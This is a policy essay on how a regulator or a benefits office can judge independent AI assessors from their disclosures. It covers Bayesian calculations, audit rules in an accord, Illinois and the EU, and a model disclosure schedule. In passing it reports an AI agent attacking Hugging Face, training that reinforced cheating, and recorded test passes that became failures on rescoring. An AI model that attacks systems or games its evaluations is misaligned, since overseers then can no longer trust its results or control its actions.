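Leaving out the revenue share also counts as evidence. Suppose half of reliable assessors state this figure without being asked, and a quarter of unreliable ones do. The ratio for leaving it out is 0.50/0.75, or about 0.67. If the omission is unrelated to the rest of the package, the joint ratio falls from 4 to about 2.7, and the chance that the assessor is reliable falls from 80% to 73%. The chance of a serious flaw rises from 5.5% to 6.5%, which is just over the limit and reverses the decision.

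Confidentiality is a poor excuse in this case. The firm has already published the fee, and its total revenue is its own information, so it doesn't need the developer's permission to say what percentage of that revenue the fee represents.

The office should therefore ask the firm directly. If 90% of reliable firms and 60% of unreliable ones would answer, a refusal has a ratio of 0.10/0.40, or 0.25. This replaces the 0.67, because both ratios are for the firm's failure to disclose the same information. Multiplying it by the 4 from the firm's other disclosures gives 1, so a refusal would cancel everything the firm had gained from them.

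The missing total doesn't get a separate penalty, because the wide range for the unfavourable reports already allows for it. But an office that works only from what the report states will probably overlook both gaps. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2017) reports experiments in which some people fully corrected for information they hadn't seen, while many others ignored it completely.

### Starting from 30%

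Since so many assessors are new, an office might reasonably think that only 30% of them are reliable, instead of 50%.

| Joint ratio | Chance of a serious flaw, starting from 50% | Starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10.8 (signals multiplied) | 3.8% | 5.2% |
| 4 (one package) | 5.5% | 7.8% |
| 2.7 (one package, revenue share missing) | 6.5% | 9.1% |

An official who multiplies the signals would approve the agent from either starting point. An official who treats them together as one piece of evidence would approve it only when starting from 50%, and one who also counts the missing revenue share would reject it from either starting point.

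An official who starts from 30% would need the disclosures to have a joint ratio of 6.8 to bring the risk under the limit, compared with 2.9 for one who starts from 50%. Two officials who disagree about this report may therefore be disagreeing about assessors in general. They can settle some of that by finding out how well assessors have detected planted flaws, instead of arguing about this firm's disclosures.

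### Turning the answer into a decision

The office has four options, and it can combine some of them.

The evidence doesn't support letting the agent decide applications alone. The risk is slightly over the limit even from the more generous starting point, and the report doesn't cover applications in other languages.

One option is to **accept the report for a narrower use**, in which the agent points out possible errors and a caseworker decides every application. The limit of 6.25% assumed that approving a flawed system does 15 times as much harm as approving a sound one does good. If caseworkers' checks reduced that ratio to nine, the limit would rise to 10%, and the report would meet it from both starting points.

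That works only if the caseworkers really check. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, point out that an agent is more autonomous in practice than on paper if people approve its proposals by reflex. They suggest recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal, and sometimes inserting a wrong one to see whether anyone notices, all of which a benefits office could do.

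It could also start small. In Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026), Amanda Renteria, who runs the nonprofit Code for America, recommends trying such systems in small counties and watching for sharp drops in eligibility. A 2025 memo from OMB, the White House budget office, exempts federal pilots from its minimum safeguards for high-impact AI if the pilots are limited in scale and duration and meet other conditions, including letting people opt out where possible. The memo doesn't bind state offices, but they could copy those conditions.

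The office should ask for specific records, because a general request for "further assurance" invites more boilerplate. It should ask the assessor for its number of signed contracts and serious failures over the past three years, the share of its revenue last year that came from the developer, and the agent's saved answers to the 400 applications, along with the scoring rules. It should also ask the developer to name every other assessor that has tested the agent.

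The saved answers are especially useful because someone else can rescore them without running the agent again. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) did this for five AI agents on 97 professional tasks. When they ran the original grading code on the saved work, between two and nine of each agent's recorded passes became failures.

**Commission a repeat test.** A second assessor could test the same version of the agent on new applications.

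### More disclosure or a second test

To compare the last two options, suppose that approving a sound agent is worth $1 million and approving a flawed one does $15 million of harm. The office starts with the 6.5% risk and refuses approval unless it learns something reassuring. The values below are averages over good and bad outcomes, before subtracting the cost of getting the information.

| What the office gets | Risk if the outcome is good | Average value |
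|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 6.5% | $0 |
| Documents that 80% of reliable and 20% of unreliable firms could produce | 3.8% | $240,000 |
| Certainty about whether the first assessor is reliable | 2.6% | $410,000 |
| Independent test by a firm with a 50% chance of being reliable | 2.8% | $500,000 |
| Independent test by a reliable firm | 0.7% | $790,000 |
| Test by a reliable firm that misses 60% of the flaws the first assessor missed | 4.2% | $300,000 |

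One independent test, even by a firm of doubtful quality, is more useful here than knowing for certain whether the first assessor is reliable, because it produces new evidence about the agent. It can also include forged documents and applications in Spanish, which the first assessor left out.

The documents are still worth requesting because they cost almost nothing. A repeat test might cost $150,000, but it would add about $470,000 of value even if the documents are good, so the office should get both for this agent. For a small project with a tenth of the benefits and harms, the repeat test would be worth at most $79,000, and the office should settle for the documents or a narrower use.

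The last row of the table shows how much independence matters. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same problem in medicine. If two tests tend to make the same mistakes, the second is less likely to catch a case the first missed.

Hiring a different firm isn't enough if both firms use similar AI graders. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges provided only about as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Humans share blind spots too. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs that people wrote independently to the same specification failed together far more often than expected.

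The second assessor should therefore write its own applications, run each one several times, and have people score at least a sample of the answers. When Sediqin and colleagues repeated 50 tasks five times, between 18% and 46% of the tasks, depending on the agent, moved between pass, partial credit and fail. Where a recorded pass was unstable, the repeat runs did worse on average. A score over 400 applications would vary less than the result of one task, but each family gets only one decision.

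An office that can't afford a second assessor can run a small test itself. OMB tells federal agencies that can't see a system's code or data to query it and observe the answers, among other methods. The benefits office could give the agent 200 closed cases in which caseworkers had carefully confirmed that the family qualified. If the agent wrongly rejects 5% of such families, the office should see about ten errors.

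### What a score can't do, and how firms could game it

No ratio can extend a pass to something the assessor didn't test. If a quarter of the office's applicants write in Spanish and the assessor didn't test the agent in Spanish, the report gives no direct evidence about how the agent treats them, however honest and competent the assessor is. Some gaps should therefore block approval, whatever else the report contains. Hsu and colleagues take this approach in their proposed profiles of AI agents. Failing one minimum safety requirement blocks the profile even if average performance is high, and the overall level of assurance is that of the weakest part.

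Ratios learned in one area may also not hold in another. *Correlation of quality measures with estimates of treatment effect in meta-analyses* found that individual measures of a clinical trial's quality weren't reliably associated with the size of the treatment effect it reported across different areas of medicine. Likewise, a disclosure that distinguishes good assessors from bad ones in hacking tests might be useless in tests of benefits software.

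Firms could also use a published scoring formula to choose disclosures that raise their scores. A firm could split one disclosure into four. If each part earned a ratio of 1.5, the product would be about 5, although readers would have learned nothing extra. It could also announce limitations that no client minds, or release three unfavourable reports about very small customers that had already left. An unreliable firm could do all of this without testing any better, and the office's old ratios would then be too high.

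The office can make this harder by giving one ratio to each group of related disclosures, and by checking one randomly chosen claim in each report against invoices, contracts or saved answers. It should also keep a record of which assessors passed systems that later failed a repeat test. Firms can easily copy one another's disclosures, but they would have to find more flaws to improve that record.

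## Writing disclosure requirements into rules and standards

A regulator can make useful disclosures compulsory, but this changes what readers can infer from them. In the earlier example, opening records to outsiders raised the chance that an assessor was reliable from 50% to 80%, because reliable firms were four times as likely as unreliable ones to do it. If a law makes every firm open its records, both kinds of firm are equally likely to do it, and the chance goes back to 50%.

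### What readers can still learn from a compulsory disclosure

When every firm has to answer a question, the answers can still help separate reliable firms from unreliable ones. Suppose all assessors must state what share of their revenue comes from the developer, and that 20% of reliable firms and 50% of unreliable ones report more than a quarter. A figure above a quarter then has a likelihood ratio of 0.4, which lowers the chance that a firm is reliable from 50% to 29%. A lower figure has a ratio of 1.6, which raises the chance from 50% to 62%. Under a voluntary system, many of the firms with high figures would have left them out.

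Regulators have good reason to require disclosure, because Jin and colleagues found that many people are too lenient when information is withheld. In theory, the rule would be unnecessary if readers assumed the worst about any missing figure.

A rule can also allow regulators to punish lies and compare firms' answers. If it defines revenue from the developer to include joint products and free computing, a regulator can compare the figures of 20 firms. Without a common definition, the most candid firm may look the most compromised because it reports revenue that other firms leave out.

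Refusing to answer also becomes more informative, as long as someone enforces the rule. If 2% of reliable firms and 15% of unreliable ones fail to file, a missing answer has a likelihood ratio of about 0.13 and lowers the chance that a firm is reliable from 50% to 12%. If enforcement is as weak as it was for the American law on posting clinical trial results, perhaps 40% of reliable firms and 50% of unreliable ones will fail to file. The ratio is then 0.8, and a missing answer lowers the chance only to 44%.

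### What to require, leave voluntary or ban

| Treatment | What it suits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Require disclosure | Fees, ownership, job talks, test plans, redactions, total number of assessments | Someone can check the answer, and it's useful even when every firm gives one |
| Leave voluntary | Warranties, cooling-off periods, research into the firm's own mistakes | Firms could easily water down a compulsory version |
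| Ban the arrangement | Fees that depend on the result, shares in the developer, testing safeguards the firm designed, a client's veto over publication | Readers can't tell how far to discount the finding |
| Let a third party choose | The selection of the assessor | Disclosure doesn't remove the hope of another contract |

Some disclosures should stay voluntary. If a rule required every assessor to publish one failure of its own methods each year, most firms would report something trivial, and a firm that published a serious failure would no longer stand out.

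Bans make sense where readers can't use a disclosure. If an assessor disclosed that it would earn an extra $200,000 for a pass, readers would know which way it might be biased but not whether the bias had changed the result. In the coin-jar experiment, warning people about that kind of incentive didn't protect them.

Other business with the developer is harder to classify, because a small training contract probably does little harm. A rule could ban the assessment if the assessor's other business with the developer is worth more than the assessment, and require disclosure of anything smaller. This rule would have disqualified Arthur Andersen at Enron, where its consulting fees were slightly higher than its audit fees.

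### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now includes xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. A company sets up internal controls on its models, an internal team checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports.

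The companies had a large part in writing the voluntary accord on AI standards. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg said the executives drafted the list of principles. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duties, and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

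On December 3 the White House published a commitment by each of the companies to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls by January 31. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor hired in December may also have to wait until February to learn the minimum standards it is auditing against, which the company being audited will have written.

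Desai's main criticism is that the accord doesn't define independence, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. A developer could plausibly count METR's study of a training run, Goodfire's help with debugging or Accenture's paid testing as the work of an "independent external auditor or evaluator".

The accord leaves room to fix this gap. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes a line suggesting that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. But a statute that copied the accord's wording would have the same gap.

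### Illinois and the other states

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July, is the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the act covers all developers of very large models, but its heavier requirements, including the audit, apply only to those whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. From January 1, 2028, these larger developers must hire an independent auditor each year to assess whether they have substantially complied with the act.

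The developer may pay the auditor but can't make payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor's report must name the people who worked on it, describe their conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed them, and explain what it reviewed. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

These rules settle only some of the arguments that the accord leaves open. Anthropic's reported stake in Goodfire, if it still holds one, would stop Goodfire from auditing Anthropic but probably not from auditing OpenAI. Accenture is a harder case. It could audit Anthropic if "financial interest" means only shares, but not if the term includes income from a joint business.

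The audit also has a narrow purpose. According to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), it confirms that companies comply with their own safety standards. A developer with an undemanding safety plan could therefore pass more easily than one with an ambitious plan. The act is also about catastrophes, such as an incident that seriously injures or kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, so it wouldn't normally cover a benefits agent that wrongly turned away hungry families.

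Redaction is another weakness. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive only the redacted report, and DLA Piper (2026) found no provision that explicitly entitles any state body to the full one. The developer must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so the attorney general might obtain it in a lawsuit. But an official would first need to suspect a problem from a report the developer had redacted.

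The penalties are also modest, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that barely qualifies, a first fine is at most 0.2% of revenue.

California and New York require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but don't require them to hire any. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiation heavily influenced by the industry. California's two laws of September 2026 instead set standards for verification organisations and create a registry of evaluators. A registry would be a natural place to keep assessors' disclosures.

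A federal law could eventually replace some of these requirements. Illinois can treat a developer as compliant if the developer follows federal rules that the state agency considers substantially equivalent. If a federal audit requirement didn't define independence, the agency would have a reason not to accept it as equivalent.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on providers of general-purpose models, and companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025 but later signed the White House accord.

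Signatories generally have to bring in qualified independent evaluators for models that pose the most serious risks. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that these evaluators must get adequate access, information and time. A signatory can do without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception is reasonable while experts are scarce, but a company could claim it after a half-hearted search. A regulator could ask for the advertisement, the names of the firms that applied and the reason for rejecting each one.

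The Commission can also appoint its own experts to evaluate a model, and they must be independent of every AI provider, not just the one whose model they are evaluating. This rule is much stricter than the one in Illinois, and it would probably exclude Accenture and any firm that a rival developer controlled. The rule doesn't apply to assessors that companies hire themselves.

| | White House accord | Illinois act | EU code and AI Act |
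|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding, with audits from 2028 | Voluntary code, binding act |
| Who chooses the assessor | Developer | Developer | Developer, or the Commission for its own evaluations |
| Meaning of "independent" | Undefined | No financial interest in either direction | Strictest for the Commission's own experts |
| Largest fine | None | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

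For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum European penalty would be $300 million, a hundred times the Illinois maximum for a single violation.

### Accreditation standards and assurance levels

The Illinois audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. It isn't clear what those are for frontier AI, though existing international standards cover parts of the auditing work.

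ISO/IEC 17025 requires testing laboratories to validate their methods, estimate the uncertainty of their results and, where possible, compare their performance with that of other laboratories. The standard suits model testing, and laboratories could compare their performance on systems with planted flaws. ISO/IEC 17020 is for inspection, which relies more on professional judgement. Its 2012 edition sorts inspection bodies by independence. Type A bodies are independent of the organisations involved, type B bodies inspect only for their own parent organisation, and type C bodies may also design or supply the kind of thing they inspect. ISO/IEC 42006 is for firms that certify how a company manages AI, and it bans them from consulting for their clients.

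A rule-maker could borrow the idea of types and require every report to state the assessor's type. Readers would then know whether the assessor came from a company that also sold AI systems. But even a type A body can take its fee from the client it inspects, so the label wouldn't settle who should choose and pay the assessor.

Accreditation also covers only a specified scope. A laboratory accredited to test network security may have no experience with models that hide their aims, so a law should name the kind of test the accreditation must cover. The best test for a new danger may be only a few weeks old, and nobody will have validated it yet. A regulator could accept such tests if the report clearly marked them as experimental.

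In January, Brundage and colleagues proposed describing audits by four AI Assurance Levels. They run from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checking that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Readers can tell from the level how thoroughly the auditor could investigate. Stating the level would help with the accord, where "external auditor" could mean either extreme. But the level needs to appear beside the audit's scope, since a very thorough audit of one product is no evidence about another.

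### Where the proposals disagree

Few people want to ban for-profit assessors, though some proposals would restrict their income. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that Brundage runs, refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of several companies' models. For the field as a whole, Brundage has suggested pooled funding or a rule that "auditees can pay but not select", MINT Research reports. The second option is close to the system Gujarat adopted, and regulating who selects assessors is better than regulating their legal form. A ban on for-profit firms would exclude Apollo and Gray Swan when assessors are already scarce, and nonprofits can have financial ties too, as Transluce does through donations from developers' employees.

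Illinois bans financial interests between auditors and developers, while AEF-1 relies on disclosure when a competitor holds a stake in the assessor. That difference seems about right for small stakes, but a rule should go further than either and ban a competitor from controlling the assessor, whether through shares, a loan or a large contract.

The proposals differ more over publication. Under the accord, reports go to a committee of the developer's board. Illinois requires a redacted public version, and Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much evidence as they can. Even groups that campaign for auditing find publication difficult. When AVERI tested one of Google's Gemini models this summer, it gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score. AVERI was trying out a method, but the public still learned nothing about whether the model was safe.

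People disagree most about liability. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center as arguing that AI's risks require "robust legal liability" as well as regulation. Illinois allows only the attorney general to sue under its act, so an injured person would have to rely on other laws. Rules for assessors could sensibly start with liability for false statements about plain facts, such as fees and shareholdings.

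Even if all these disputes were settled, an assessor with no conflicts could still run a poor test or answer an unimportant question. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, warns that badly designed assessment rules could overlook the most important risks and "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites New York City's hiring law, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Its companion article, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), adds that it is still very hard to build tests that measure what assessors intend to measure.

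### A model disclosure schedule

This schedule is a starting point for a regulator that keeps a register of approved assessors. It assumes that bans on result-dependent fees, cross-ownership, client vetoes and testing one's own designs are already in force. The deadlines and penalties are suggestions.

| Item | When | Who checks it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee, its share of revenue for the firm and the assessing unit, and other business with the developer | Before the contract, updated at publication | An accountant, against invoices | Five times the fee for a false figure |
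| Investors, job talks and personal ties over the past four years | Before the contract, and within five days of a change | The regulator, for a random sample of reports | The regulator marks the report "not independent" |
| Every assessor the developer has approached about the system | When the contract is signed | The regulator, against assessors' lists of contracts | A fine on the developer |
| Version, tests, pass mark and exclusions, with who asked for each exclusion | Before the first test | The regulator, which dates the plan and compares it with the report | The developer can't use the result to show compliance |
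| Access requested and refused, and who could end it | At publication | The regulator, by asking both sides separately | A public correction, then a fine |
| What the developer removed and whether it affects the conclusions | At publication | The regulator, from the full report | The regulator publishes anything wrongly removed |
| Number of contracts, completed and abandoned assessments, inconclusive results and serious failures | Yearly | An accountant, against signed contracts | Suspension from the register until the firm files |
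| Saved answers and scoring rules | Kept for five years | A second team, which rescores a random 20% of assessments | Removal after repeated serious errors |

The schedule requires the plan to state who asked for each exclusion because the finished report may not. After an OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face, three researchers investigated for METR under a scope agreed with OpenAI. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. According to MINT Research, the scope excluded the question of how the behaviour had arisen during training. OpenAI's account, published the same day, included evidence that complex cheating had increased during a relevant training run and that training had then reinforced it. The exclusion may have been a practical way to finish quickly, but it left OpenAI as the only source on a central question.

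Penalties should reflect the chance of detection. If an assessor could gain $400,000 by hiding something, a $1 million fine, the maximum for a first violation in Illinois, would deter it only if the chance of getting caught was above 40%. An accountant with the invoices could probably find a false revenue figure that often. Undisclosed friendships are probably harder to detect, so for those the schedule relies on labelling the report instead of a large fine.

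Rules should treat honest mistakes differently from lies. An assessor that miscounts three refusals and corrects the report within a week shouldn't lose its place on the register, because that would teach other firms to keep quiet about their errors.

### Objections

#### Cost to small assessors

Compliance can favour large firms if most of the cost is fixed. Suppose the schedule takes 60 hours a year plus five hours per assessment, at $100 an hour. A firm that does 20 assessments a year would pay $800 for each, and a firm that does 300 would pay $520. In the earlier example, accreditation cost the small firm $15,000 per assessment and the large one $1,000. A disclosure rule is therefore much less likely than compulsory accreditation to push small firms out of the market.

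Rescoring would cost a lot more than the paperwork, and small assessors shouldn't have to pay for it. Illinois will charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering its act, and a similar fee could pay for the second team.

#### Confidentiality

Most of the schedule concerns the assessor's own business, so it reveals few of the developer's secrets. Contracts like the one OpenAI published in 2025, which makes its own terms confidential, would have to change. A law could make such clauses unenforceable for the items on the schedule.

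The tests and the model are more sensitive, and AVERI's work with Google shows one way to protect both. Google put the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, into a sealed computing environment, and AVERI added encrypted test questions. The environment would run only code both sides had approved, so AVERI couldn't copy the model and Google couldn't read the questions. According to the project's technical report, the extra computing cost was below 5%, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review.

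The protection was incomplete because AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services helped verify that the environment was secure. The model was also small enough to run on a single chip. Even complete protection would keep only the questions and the model secret, so someone would still have to decide who may see the results.

#### Shortage of experts

Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois rules to limit the pool of qualified auditors considerably, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and AI researchers may have little auditing experience. But an accountant can compare fees with invoices, and a careful clerk can compare a plan with a report, so specialists should spend their time designing attacks and judging the results.

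The six signatories of the accord gave themselves four weeks to hire auditors, which favours firms they already know. Illinois allows more than a year. A regulator could use that time to run a trial with planted flaws and publish which assessors found them, so that developers and the public would know more about the candidates before the first compulsory audit.

#### Box-ticking

Cooley (2026) sees the Illinois act as part of a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their methods work. Assessors' disclosures could easily become documentation that doesn't show this, with every firm buying the same template and regulators checking only that each box contains some text.

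Asking for figures and dates makes templates less useful, because a consultant can't write a firm's revenue share for it. Random checks help because a firm doesn't know which answer an accountant will examine. The regulator should also test the schedule itself. After two years, it could compare assessors' answers with how many planted flaws they found and how often a second team overturned their scores. It should drop any question whose answers neither predict those results nor help to expose a conflict or a missing report.
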